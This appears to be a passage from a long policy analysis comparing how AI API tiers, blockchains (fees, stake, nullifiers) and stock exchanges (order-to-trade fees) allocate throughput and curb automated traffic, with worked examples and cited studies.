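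The gap between OpenAI's top and bottom tiers used to be much wider. According to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI raised the bottom tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in September 2025 and left the top tier's at 40 million. That cut the ratio between the two limits from about 1,300 to 80. Customers can also buy more than the published top tier offers. *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* (Curry, 2026) describes one- to three-year contracts under which customers can request more than a billion tokens a minute, 1,000 times the Build limit.

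### Two operators with the same agent

Suppose two operators run the same purchasing agent on Astra, one on the Build tier and the other on the Grow tier. Each reply counts as 10,000 tokens, each copy of the agent produces a reply every six seconds, and checking one supplier takes two replies.

| | Build | Grow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a minute | 100 | 4,000 |
| Copies running at once | 10 | 400 |
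| Suppliers checked in a minute | 50 | 2,000 |
| Time to check 2,000 suppliers | 40 minutes | 1 minute |

If nearly all the tokens are uncached input, checking 2,000 suppliers costs either operator about $320. The Build operator can do that once before reaching its monthly ceiling, and the Grow operator can do it 625 times.

The gap between the two operators narrows when messages are short, because the Grow operator reaches its request limit before its token limit. At 1,200 tokens a message, the Build operator can send 833 messages a minute and the Grow operator can send 15,000, or 18 times as many.

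### Throughput, waiting time and refusals

A higher tier increases throughput, the total amount of work per minute, but doesn't make any single reply faster. In the example, each copy of the agent still takes six seconds to reply, whatever its operator's tier.

Operators can pay separately for shorter waits. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers replies up to 2.5 times as fast, but they count towards the same rate limit as ordinary ones, so a customer already at its token limit would get no more total output. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists prices of $16 and $80 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, twice the standard rate.

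A faster service, Ultrafast, runs on Cerebras chips. OpenAI advertised it in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) as "turning speed into a competitive advantage", and the trading firm Jane Street was among the first to try it. Ultrafast ran the GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as standard processing. At those speeds, a 500-token reply takes about 9 seconds in standard mode, 4 in Fast mode and 0.7 in Ultrafast.

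Neither a higher tier nor a faster mode guarantees that the service will accept a request at a busy time. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums", and OpenAI returns an error when a model is overloaded. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes an option for large companies to buy capacity that stays available at peak demand. The customer reserves an amount in dollars per minute, which OpenAI adds to the customer's rate limit. If a customer reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75, OpenAI charges the ordinary price for the extra 75 cents of usage.

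| Purchase | Tokens a minute | Time to write one reply | At peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tier | Up to 40 times as many | The same | The service may still be overloaded |
| Fast mode | The same limit | As little as two fifths | 99.9 percent uptime guarantee |
| Reserved Tier | The usual limit plus the reservation | Depends on the mode | The reserved capacity stays available |

Google caps priority traffic at 30% of a customer's standard limit, so a customer can't pay to move all its traffic ahead of everyone else's.

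OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer that has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. If traffic grows faster, OpenAI may refuse requests even when the customer has quota left. Unlike the tiers, this rule restrains the largest senders most, and it would soon interrupt a loop whose traffic doubled every ten seconds.

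### The advantage of the first offer

A seller's agent has good reason to pay for speed if buyers' agents take the first offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used a simulated market built at Microsoft to test whether they do. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The customers' agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

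Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the study, gives average results for several models:

| Model | Chose first offer | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The effect was smallest with GPT-4.1 and contractors, where the agent chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. That ratio of 4.5 is well below the headline range. The preference for first offers is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because all these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. With only 15 purchases, moving one from the first seller to the third would cut Claude's ratio from 14 to 6.5.

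The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. This suggests that they can compare options they see together but often buy before the other offers arrive. Some agents favour one position even when they see all the options at once. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent chose the first of two products in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first of two neutral listings 80 to 97 percent of the time, while Claude chose it 21 percent.

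Moving first can also win a better price. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that made the first offer asked for some profit, while the other side almost always opened with an offer that left itself none.

### What speed is worth to a seller

Suppose three similar sellers compete for each order, a sale brings $5 of profit, and the first to reply wins 80 percent of the time. If all three are equally fast, each wins a third of the orders and earns an average of $1.67 per request, compared with $4 for a seller that always replies first.

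A reply that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 costs 1.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price and 3.2 cents in Fast mode. The extra 1.6 cents brings in $2.33, so every seller has a reason to pay it. Once all three do, each gets a third of the orders again but has a higher bill. Buyers get faster replies but no better offers.

The study gives less support for buying throughput to search more widely. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the value customers got fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, got more poor offers early on, and tended to accept them. The Grow operator's search of 2,000 suppliers could therefore end in a worse purchase than a search of 50, unless its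 agent compares the offers properly.

### What a simulated market can show

In a simulation, researchers can keep the businesses the same and change only the order of their offers, which is hard to do in a real market. They can also test a new market rule without risking anyone's money.

Magentic Marketplace can't show how much money a second of delay is worth in a real market. Its customers, menus and prices were synthetic, and a purchase had no value unless it met all of a customer's requirements. The researchers ran each experiment five times. The agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so no seller could discover the benefit of speed and invest in it. Sellers didn't race each other on speed in the simulation, so such a race is only a prediction from the results.

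The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait for more offers. Operators can test whether an agent does so before they let it buy anything. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, a model must overcome the first-offer bias before its preferences can be measured.

### Arguments for spending tiers

Tiers help a provider decide whom to trust with scarce computing capacity. Google uses them to manage the total load, keep access equitable and give higher quotas to users with a strong payment history, according to its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Anthropic sets low starting limits to guard against fraud, so that someone with a stolen payment card can run up a bill of only a few hundred dollars, instead of $200,000, before the company notices.

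Prepaid credit and reservations also help recover the cost of hardware kept ready for a customer's busiest minute. The tiers do this only indirectly, because a token costs the same in every tier.

Payment also removes one reason to open Sybil accounts, because an operator pays for each token whichever account it uses. But splitting traffic can still raise the operator's limit, and OpenAI's thresholds do little to discourage that. Forty Build accounts require $200 of credit and together allow 40 million tokens a minute, while a single Grow account with the same limit requires $500. The operator can spend all the credit on its own agents, so the extra accounts may cost it nothing. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to recognise that the accounts belong to one operator, as it tries to do for the growth limit in Fast mode. That limit covers all of a customer's projects and organisations, according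 to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

Google's 30-day wait makes it harder to assemble many top-tier accounts at short notice.

### Arguments against them

Customers in lower tiers pay the same price per token for a worse service. In *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the old bottom tier had a thousandth of the capacity available to others. With a limit of 30,000 tokens a minute, a single call could fail. The threshold for OpenAI's top tier is now $500, which is trivial for a company but can be an obstacle for a student or hobbyist.

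The limits are loosest for the operators who can run the most agents, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow agents down. A runaway loop that sends only input to Astra at the full rate costs $8 a minute in Build and $320 a minute in Grow, or $80 and $3,200 if someone stops it after ten minutes. The Grow operator may be better able to absorb the loss, but other people's agents also have to handle 40 times as much traffic. OpenAI refuses further requests once a customer reaches a hard spending limit, but only if the customer has chosen to set one. Its spending alerts only send a notification.

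Resale and pooled keys also weaken the link between a limit and the person behind an agent. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an ordinary commercial gateway that lets Vercel's customers use the model with a Vercel key. OpenAI's limit on an organisation doesn't determine how a reseller divides the capacity among its users. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* describes access to the same model under AWS's own terms, so an operator with accounts at both companies can combine the two quotas.

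### Equal limits within a negotiation

A marketplace can reduce the advantage sellers get from paying for speed, even if model providers keep their tiers. It could collect offers for 15 seconds and then show them to the buyer's agent together, in random order because some agents favour the first offer listed. A seller that needs 9 seconds to reply would then have the same chance of being seen as one that needs 0.7.

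*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a similar rule in a simulated auction. In each round, four merchants bid at the same time without seeing one another's offers, and the customer takes the best one, so replying first has no value.

A faster seller still has some advantage because it can do more work before the deadline. In 15 seconds, Ultrafast can write about 11,000 tokens and standard processing about 800, so the faster agent can do more reasoning about its offer. That advantage at least gives sellers a reason to make better offers, and a marketplace could reduce the advantage by allowing more time.

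Equal caps on messages would stop a well-funded agent from overwhelming the other side in a negotiation. If each party may send six messages a minute per negotiation, the Build operator from the earlier example can run 16 negotiations at once at that rate, and the Grow operator can run 666. Both negotiate at the same speed, but the Grow operator still has far more chances to find a good deal. A second cap, on the total messages a buyer sends to one seller, would stop the buyer from getting around the first cap by opening many negotiations with that seller.

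OpenAI already has an equal cap of this kind for vector stores, which are searchable collections of a customer's documents. It accepts up to 300 requests a minute to add files to each store and lists no higher limit for customers who spend more.

The marketplace has to enforce such caps because a model provider can't tell which negotiation each of a customer's requests belongs to. The marketplace also has to recognise when several accounts act for the same buyer.

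## Allocating throughput by fees and stake on blockchains

Anyone can submit transactions to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and a program can create a new sending address in a fraction of a second. A quota for each address would therefore be easy to evade, so blockchains allocate their capacity by money spent on fees or locked up as stake.

Bots send much of the traffic on blockchains with lower fees, and the public records show how fast these bots respond to limits based on fees and stake.

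### Ethereum's rising fee

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds and measures the computing work in each transaction in units called gas. Since 2021, a rule known as EIP-1559 has set a base fee, a price per unit of gas that every transaction in the block must pay. Paradigm's *Analysis of EIP-1559* describes a target of 10 million gas per block and a ceiling of 20 million. After each block, the software adjusts the fee:

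```
new fee = old fee * (1 + (gas used - target) / (8 * target))
```

A full block uses twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5 percent, the largest change allowed. An empty block lowers it by the same percentage. Twenty full blocks in a row take four minutes and multiply the fee by 1.125^20, or about 10.5.

The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to anyone. Otherwise, whoever builds a block could fill it with junk transactions and get the fees back. Senders in a hurry can add a tip, which the block's builder keeps.

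Suppose a looping agent pays 1 cent per message and has $100 in its wallet. It can send 10,000 messages at that price, but fewer than 1,000 at the price reached after twenty full blocks. The wallet balance limits total spending, so the loop ends when the money runs out, unless the owner has set up automatic top-ups. The fee rises too slowly to stop a short burst, because it takes six full blocks, or 72 seconds, to double.

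A bot will keep paying a fee as long as it earns more than the fee. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models bots that look for arbitrage, the chance to buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another. In the model, bots keep adding attempts until another one would no longer make a profit.

In a simple case, one transaction in a block creates an opportunity worth v, and the first bot attempt after it takes the whole amount. If N attempts land in random order, each earns v/(N + 1) on average. With a fee of f per attempt, bots stop adding attempts when

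```
N = v / f - 1
```

If the opportunity is worth $1 and each attempt costs 1 cent, bots make 99 attempts in the block. Doubling the fee cuts this to 49, but the bots still spend almost a dollar in total. If the opportunity is worth $10, they make 499 attempts even at the higher fee.

### Two outages on a nearly free network

Solana, a faster blockchain, charges a base fee of 5,000 lamports (0.000005 SOL, the network's currency) per signature, according to *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025). At $100 per SOL, a million single-signature transactions cost $500. Senders pay the fee even if a transaction fails, but not if the network drops it before processing.

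On 14 September 2021, Grape Protocol began selling a new token on the Solana blockchain at 12:00 UTC, and bots flooded the network trying to buy it. The load peaked at 400,000 transactions a second, according to a Solana Foundation statement in The Block's *Solana experiences transaction stoppage as developers report ‘intermittent instability’* (2021). The Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021) explains that a queue for forwarding transactions had no size limit. The queue crashed many validators, the computers that process transactions and agree on the ledger, by using up their memory. The network was offline for 17 hours.

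On 30 April 2022, bots competed to buy a new NFT, a digital collectible. The price was fixed and the first buyer to get through won, so each bot had a reason to send as many attempts as possible. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) reports a load of 6 million transactions a second, with more than 100 gigabits a second reaching individual validators. Too few of the validators' own votes got through, memory ran out again, and the network produced no blocks for seven hours.

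The foundation found no evidence of a deliberate attack. It said the 2022 load was 100 times the September 2021 level, but the two published peaks differ by a factor of only 15.

A higher fee alone would not have protected the validators, because most of the 6 million transactions a second filled the network connections and memory without reaching the step where Solana charges a fee. Bots would also have gained much less by flooding the sale if the seller had used an auction in which the price starts high and falls.

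### A new protocol, priority fees and stake

Solana used to accept transactions over UDP, which gave validators no good way to identify a sender or tell it to slow down. According to Helius' *Solana Gulf Stream*, Solana switched in late 2022 to QUIC, which sets up a connection first and can control how fast data arrives. *Agave 4.0 Patch Notes* (Wong, 2026) describes the removal of the UDP route from Agave, a widely used validator program.

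Solana also added priority fees. A sender can offer to pay extra per unit of computing, which gives validators a financial reason to process the highest offers first. Each transaction lists in advance the data it will change, and two transactions can't change the same data at once. A rush for one NFT should therefore raise fees for its buyers while fees for unrelated payments stay low. Blockworks, a news and research company, reported that some apps didn't support priority fees and that Solana's fees were still too low to deter bots.

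The third change, stake-weighted quality of service, took effect in early 2024. Validators lock up SOL, known as stake, to take part in running the network. The leader, the validator whose turn it is to build a block, reserved 80 percent of its capacity for senders with stake. Each one's share is

```
share of reserved capacity = sender's stake / total stake
```

Suppose the reserved capacity is 100,000 transactions a second. A validator with 1 percent of the stake can send 1,000 transactions a second. If it splits its stake equally among ten accounts, each account has 0.1 percent and can send 100, so the total is still 1,000.

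Splitting stake among too many accounts loses priority. According to Triton's *Evolution of Solana's stake-weighted quality of service from the Agave side*, a sender with less than about 1/50,000 of the total stake is treated as having none. If an operator with 1 percent of the total stake divided it equally among more than 500 accounts, every account would fall below that threshold.

Senders without stake shared 500 connections, with a limit of eight for each IP address, so about 62 addresses could occupy them all. The capacity reserved for staked senders often sat idle. Agave's developers have since raised the 500 connections to 2,000. In version 4.0, they also stopped limiting staked senders unless load reaches 95 percent of capacity, at which point each sender's share again depends on its stake. Triton, which sells transaction-sending services, reports that load never reached that level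 during a three-week test on live validators.

### What happened to failed transactions

Solana Compass' *Solana marks 30 consecutive months without a network-wide outage* dates the last complete halt to 6 February 2024, so the network has stayed up through later surges, including one in January 2025. Rate limiting doesn't fully explain this record, because a second, independently written validator program now also protects the network from a bug in the first.

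Failed transactions remained common for longer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 53 days between August 2023 and July 2024 and found that 52 percent of transactions failed, not counting validators' votes. Transactions from accounts they identified as bots failed 58 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for accounts they identified as run by people. They could classify the senders of only about 27 percent of the transactions, so the rates across all bots and all people may differ from these figures.

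The failure rate reached 75 percent for a couple of days in April 2024, soon after Solana introduced stake weighting. Blockworks' *Lightspeed Newsletter* reported that it was still 59 percent after an upgrade that month. Zheng and colleagues saw a marked drop after 16 June, which they suggest may be due to a validator update six days earlier. By mid-2025 the rate was down to about 30 percent, according to Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2025).

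These failure rates are a poor test of stake weighting, which determines whose transactions reach the leader. A failed transaction has already reached the leader, and most often it fails because the price has moved or the opportunity has gone. If bots get more of their attempts to the leader, the failure rate can rise even though the network is working better. Counting dropped transactions would be more informative, but they leave no record on the ledger.

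Fees are still very low. Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) gives a median fee of $0.0004 and 9.8 billion transactions in the quarter, or about 1,250 a second.

### Bots on Ethereum's cheaper networks

Rollups are networks that process transactions cheaply and store a record of them on Ethereum. In 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured arbitrage bots on several rollups. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is profit that depends on the order of transactions.) The bots can't see other people's pending transactions, so they send attempted trades blindly and check prices when each one runs.

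One bot on Base, a rollup, made about 350 failed attempts for each successful trade. On OP Mainnet, another rollup, such bots used 57 percent of the gas but paid 9 percent of the fees. Base added capacity for 11 million gas a second between November 2024 and February 2025, and Flashbots found that bots used almost all of it. Wang and colleagues studied a longer period and estimated that bots used about half of the added capacity.

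Two operators were responsible for more than 80 percent of the bot spam on Base. They kept changing the programs that sent it, and Flashbots linked the programs by tracing their profits to the same addresses. A cap on each program would have counted them separately, whereas a fee applies to every attempt regardless of who sends it.

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it 25-fold by late February. Wang and colleagues compared traffic before and after each step. Prices are in gwei, billionths of an ether.

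| New minimum price | Change in bots' gas | Change in other gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 gwei | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 gwei | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 gwei | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 gwei | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 gwei | −20% | −3% |

Overall, the bots' share of gas fell from 27 percent to about 10 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more opportunities during the two steps when the share rose. This would fit the formula above, in which attempts increase with the value of the prize. Without a comparison network, they can't separate the fee's effect from the market's.

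The minimum price costs bots far more than ordinary users because bots need many attempts for each successful trade. The bot that Flashbots examined used about 132 million gas per successful trade. At $2,000 per ether, that gas would cost at least 5 cents under the first minimum and $1.32 under the last, while the trade in Flashbots' example yielded 12 cents. A person making a single trade with 200,000 gas would pay at least a fifth of a cent under the last minimum.

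Cutting capacity is a less selective way to limit bots. When Base lowered its gas target from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025, bots' gas use fell by 34 percent in the next 30 days, but everyone else's also fell, by 24 percent.

### Staked quotas and trading allowances

TRON and the original design of EOS let users lock up tokens for a quota of network resources instead of paying for each transaction. An account with 1 percent of the staked tokens gets 1 percent of the capacity allocated this way, and used quota recovers over a day. As on Solana, splitting the stake across accounts doesn't increase the total quota.

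Users get their tokens back when they stop staking, so staking costs them what the tokens could have earned elsewhere. At 5 percent a year, locking up $1,000 costs about 14 cents a day, however many messages the user sends. As with an entry fee, users who send fewer messages pay more for each one.

Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange, allows each address more requests as the total value of its trades grows. Suppose every dollar traded earns one request. A trader whose $100 orders succeed one time in 50 uses 50 requests to earn 100 more, while a bot whose $100 orders succeed one time in 350 uses 350 to earn 100 and soon runs out.

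New addresses need a starting allowance of requests before their first trade, so an operator could open many addresses to collect these allowances. It could also trade with itself to increase its volume, though it would pay the exchange's trading fees.

### A deposit that a sender forfeits by exceeding the limit

Rate-limiting nullifiers enforce a quota on anonymous senders. Each member pays a deposit and registers a secret number, s, in scrambled form. In every period, the member's software derives another number, a, from the secret and the date. With each message it publishes a point on a line:

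```
y = s + a * x
```

Here x comes from the text of the message. A cryptographic proof shows that the point belongs to a registered member without revealing which one. One point doesn't reveal the secret because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points determine the line.

Suppose s = 7 and a = 3. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13. A second message from the same member in the same period, with x = 5, gives y = 22. Anyone who sees both can calculate that a = (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3 and s = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. One member's messages in the same period share a label, so observers know which points to combine. Whoever recovers the secret can remove the member and claim all or part of the deposit. Real systems use much larger numbers and can allow more messages by giving each member several lines per period.

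Ten memberships require ten deposits, so splitting gains nothing here either. But an honest agent could lose its deposit by accident. Resending an identical message is harmless because it produces the same point, but if a language model rewords the message before retrying, the new text produces a second point and exposes the secret. Two copies of an agent that share one secret could make the same mistake even if neither exceeds the limit on its own. The software around the agent therefore has to count messages before sending them, and all copies must share the count.

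| Method | What buys throughput | Ten accounts instead of one | What happens to a looping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's base fee | Money spent | No gain | Pays until its wallet is empty |
| Solana's stake weighting | Stake, when the network is busy | No gain, and a loss below the minimum | Continues, up to its share when busy |
| Staked quota | Stake | No gain | Stops until the quota recovers, unless it can pay fees instead |
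| Hyperliquid's allowance | Past trades | Extra starting allowances | Slows or stops unless it completes trades |
| Rate-limiting nullifier | A deposit per membership | No gain | Can lose its deposit |

### Priority for the wealthy

Stake gives rich participants an advantage they don't use up. Someone who outbids others for a place in a block has spent the money, but a large validator keeps its stake, earns rewards on it and has priority again the next day. Chainflow's *Decoding Solana's Stake-Weighted Quality of Service (QoS) and Its Impact on Validators* notes that a few accounts controlled a substantial share of the stake in August 2022. By Triton's figures, a validator needs about 8,500 SOL to count as staked, which would be $850,000 at $100 per SOL.

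The usual defence of allocating throughput by stake is that large holders lose the most if the network fails, so they have less reason to flood it. That argument is weaker for a bot that rents access to a validator's stake. *A Guide to Stake-weighted Quality of Service on Solana* (Solana, 2024) says validators may sell capacity to the servers that forward transactions for apps and wallets. This lets small users benefit from stake they don't own, and Triton, which runs such servers, includes this access for all its customers. But those users depend on a company that can raise its price or turn them away.

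Staked senders' advantage matters much less if stake counts only during congestion, as in Agave 4.0. Triton describes a change planned for version 4.1 that would increase this advantage when the leader is overloaded. The leader would pause all traffic from senders without stake, typically for milliseconds, while staked senders kept their shares. Even a short pause could make an unstaked trading agent miss a trade. A platform could reduce this effect by reserving a small part of its capacity for senders without stake, even under full load.

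Fees also favour the wealthy, but past fees don't raise a sender's current limit the way past spending does under a model provider's tiers.

### What an agent platform would need

A platform that charged agents for messages would need a checkpoint for every message, where it could identify the sender and confirm payment before doing any resource-intensive work. Solana's experience in 2022 shows that the checkpoint itself needs protection from a flood of traffic.

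The agents would also need software that sets a maximum price per message and a total budget, because a price slows only senders that react to it, and an agent stuck in a loop might keep sending regardless. Separate prices for each recipient, similar to Solana's priority fees, would keep a rush of messages to one popular agent from raising the price of messaging the others.

Who keeps the fees can affect the incentive to limit spam. In the model by Wang and colleagues, bot spam never reduces validators' income and can increase it. *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Category Labs' summary of the study, adds that validators gain the most under the conditions that hurt users most. A platform that kept its congestion fees would have a similar reason to tolerate spam. It could avoid this by returning the fees to all users in equal shares, but only if it could tell users apart. Otherwise, people would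 open extra accounts to collect more.

A platform that allocated messages by stake would have to lock the stake for longer than the quota period. Otherwise, an operator could use up one account's quota, move the same money to another account and start again. The platform would also need a rule on lending stake, since an operator could rent stake for its agents' busiest hour.

A fee could also keep traffic at a pace a human reviewer can handle. If the target were 120 actions an hour and the fee adjusted as Ethereum's does, it would rise until agents submitted only about that many. The reviewer would then see the actions whose owners were willing to pay the most, which could leave out urgent ones whose owners would pay little, such as a request to cancel a mistaken order.

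## Tying message allowances to completed trades on exchanges

Stock exchanges also limit how many messages automated traders send, mainly in two ways. They cap messages per second on each connection, and some cap or charge for a trader's order-to-trade ratio, which is the number of order messages the trader sends for each completed trade.

An order to buy or sell at a stated price waits in the exchange's order book until someone accepts it or the trader changes or cancels it. Market makers are traders who keep offering both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between their two prices. They must change their orders whenever news moves the price, so they may legitimately send dozens of messages per trade.

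### A speed cap and a ratio

A cap on messages per second works like the limits on web services and can be set, for example, as a token bucket on each connection. It protects the exchange's computers from bursts but allows heavy steady traffic. At 100 messages a second, one connection could send 2.6 million messages in a trading day of seven hours and 20 minutes, and a trader with ten connections could send ten times as many. EU rules require trading venues to limit orders per second for each member firm, so extra connections don't raise a firm's limit.

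The ratio takes no account of speed:

```
ratio  = orders sent / trades completed
excess = orders sent - limit * trades completed
```

At a limit of 70 orders per trade, a trader with 100 trades may send 7,000 orders. If the trader sends 7,100, the ratio is 71 and the excess is 100 orders. Two more trades would raise the allowance to 7,140 and remove the excess.

Exchanges usually calculate the ratio over a day or a month, so it can't stop a burst in progress. The trader could send all 7,000 orders in one minute and stay within the limit.

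### Oslo's fee on short-lived orders

*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) studies a fee that the Oslo Stock Exchange introduced in September 2012. Traders were allowed 70 messages per completed trade, counted over a month, and paid 0.05 kroner for each message beyond that. A trader who sent 100 messages over the allowance would have owed five kroner, less than a US dollar.

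The Oslo exchange mainly counted orders that a trader cancelled or made worse within a second. It didn't count orders that stayed unchanged for longer, or changes that improved the price or the amount on offer. This favoured market makers, because when one raises both its buying and selling prices, its offer to buy improves and its offer to sell gets worse, so at most half of its changes count.

The average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 in autumn 2012. But it had already fallen to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, and the exchange announced the fee only in late May. From that spring to the autumn, depth (the value of shares on offer at the best prices) rose from 267,000 to 291,000 kroner. The spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) barely changed, and volatility fell slightly.

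To separate the fee's effect from longer trends, the researchers compared stocks with high ratios to stocks that the fee was unlikely to affect. From May to September, the ratio fell by 11 more for the high-ratio stocks, but this difference and those in depth, spreads and volatility could be due to chance.

Individual traders' records provide some further evidence. In 64 cases, a trader's ratio in a particular stock was above 50 in May, and by September these ratios had fallen by an average of 36 percent. Jørgensen and colleagues interpret the fall as a reaction to the fee. But unusually high ratios tend to fall even without a fee, and the ratios that were low in May rose by an average of 54 percent.

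### Worse trading conditions in Italy and Canada

In April 2012, the Italian exchange began charging a fee of one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000. It counted every order and calculated the ratio daily, so a firm couldn't offset a high ratio on one day with a low ratio on another.

In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries, two months before and after the change. Depth fell by about 20 percent at the best prices and 30 percent across the five best price levels. The price impact of trades rose by about 45 percent. Spreads didn't change, although Jørgensen and colleagues report that the study found a 15 percent increase. Depth also fell across all electronic venues combined, so the missing orders had not simply moved elsewhere.

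The fee was small for a trading firm, at most €1,000 a day. The Italian market regulator had asked for it, and Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected cut their orders because they feared stricter measures. A study by the regulator found that only seven firms had average ratios above 100 before the fee began. The fee brought in almost no money.

From April 2012, Canada's market regulator charged about 0.022 cents for every message, with no threshold, on top of a fee for each trade. At 71 messages per trade, the message fee adds about 1.6 cents to the cost of a trade. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that messages fell by 30 percent and spreads rose by 9 percent after the fee began. Market makers who update their prices less often are more likely to trade at an outdated price, so they widen their spreads to cover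 the risk.

Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, examined about 1.2 million trades by large investors around the same change. The fixed cost of a trade rose by about 0.03 percent of its value, but large trades moved the price about 15 percent less. Trades above roughly $2 million became cheaper overall despite the higher spreads, while smaller ones became more expensive. Large trades probably moved the price less because fast traders could no longer change their orders so cheaply when they detected a large buyer or seller.

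### Testing the design explanation in India

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions, since the Italian and Canadian fees also applied to the orders that market makers need. India has tried both designs, so its experience can help test this explanation. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas compared stocks that have futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) with similar stocks that don't. The fees applied only to futures and other derivatives.

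In October 2009 the National Stock Exchange of India began charging for high ratios of orders to trades because the volume of orders was slowing its computers. The fee counted all orders from all traders. The ratio fell by 4.2 from an average of about 26, depth rose by about 15 percent, and spreads narrowed by nearly a third. This fee had no exemptions but didn't do harm as Italy's did, which suggests that exemptions aren't what protects trading conditions. Some of the order-heavy trading moved to the ordinary share market, where the fee didn't apply.

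In July 2012 India's market regulator, SEBI, imposed a fee that covered only algorithmic orders priced more than 1 percent away from the last trade and exempted market makers. The share of orders outside that range fell by 13 percentage points, but the overall ratio of orders to trades didn't fall and trading conditions barely changed. Traders could avoid the fee by moving their orders closer to the last price.

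| Fee | What it counted | Change in messages | Change in trading conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 2012 | Mainly orders cancelled or made worse within a second | No clear fall in the ratio | None clear |
| Italy, 2012 | All orders | Sharp fall in the ratio | Depth down 20 to 30 percent |
| Canada, 2012 | Every message | Down 30 percent | Spreads up 9 percent, but large trades cheaper |
| India, 2009 | All derivatives orders | Ratio down by 4.2 | Depth up about 15 percent |
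| India, 2012 | Algorithmic derivatives orders far from the last price | No clear change in the ratio | Little change |

The results suggest that exemptions weaken a fee. Oslo's fee may have done no harm only because it changed little. The fees without exemptions had larger effects, and whether those were good or bad probably depended on who was sending the excess messages. In Italy and Canada, market makers seem to have cut back. In India in 2009, the largest fall came from a mixed group that included private money managers, and market makers then lost less to faster traders.

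The evidence from five fees in four countries is inconclusive. The Indian study matched only 39 pairs of stocks for 2009, and few of the 100 most traded stocks had a suitable match. Traders in Indian derivatives also had almost no other place to trade, since the exchange had 98 percent of that market. The Italian result is in doubt too, because Aggarwal and colleagues cite later work that found no significant effect on trading conditions over a longer period.

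### Current rules in the EU and India

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires trading venues to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) sets the technical standards, which require venues to calculate the ratio separately for each member and each financial instrument, so a firm can't offset excess orders in one share with trades in another. The British version, the FCA's *Article 2 Obligation to calculate the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions*, has the same requirement.

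The EU formula divides orders by trades and subtracts 1, to count only unexecuted orders. The trader with 7,100 orders and 100 trades would therefore have a ratio of 70, exactly at a limit of 70. Venues calculate a second ratio from the volume of orders and trades.

Each venue sets its own maximum. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposed a uniform regime for each asset class, but FESE (2021), the federation of European exchanges, objected that the maximum should depend on how much traffic each venue's and member's systems can handle. In February 2026, ESMA published guidance on algorithmic trading, which doesn't change the regulation itself. According to Global Relay's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* (2026), the guidance covers governance, testing, outsourcing and checks on orders before they reach the market.

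India widened its exemptions on 6 April 2026, when SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) took effect. An order for a stock option (the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price) is now exempt from the penalty if its price is within 40 percent or 20 rupees of the last trade, whichever is greater. Algorithmic orders from designated market makers are also exempt.

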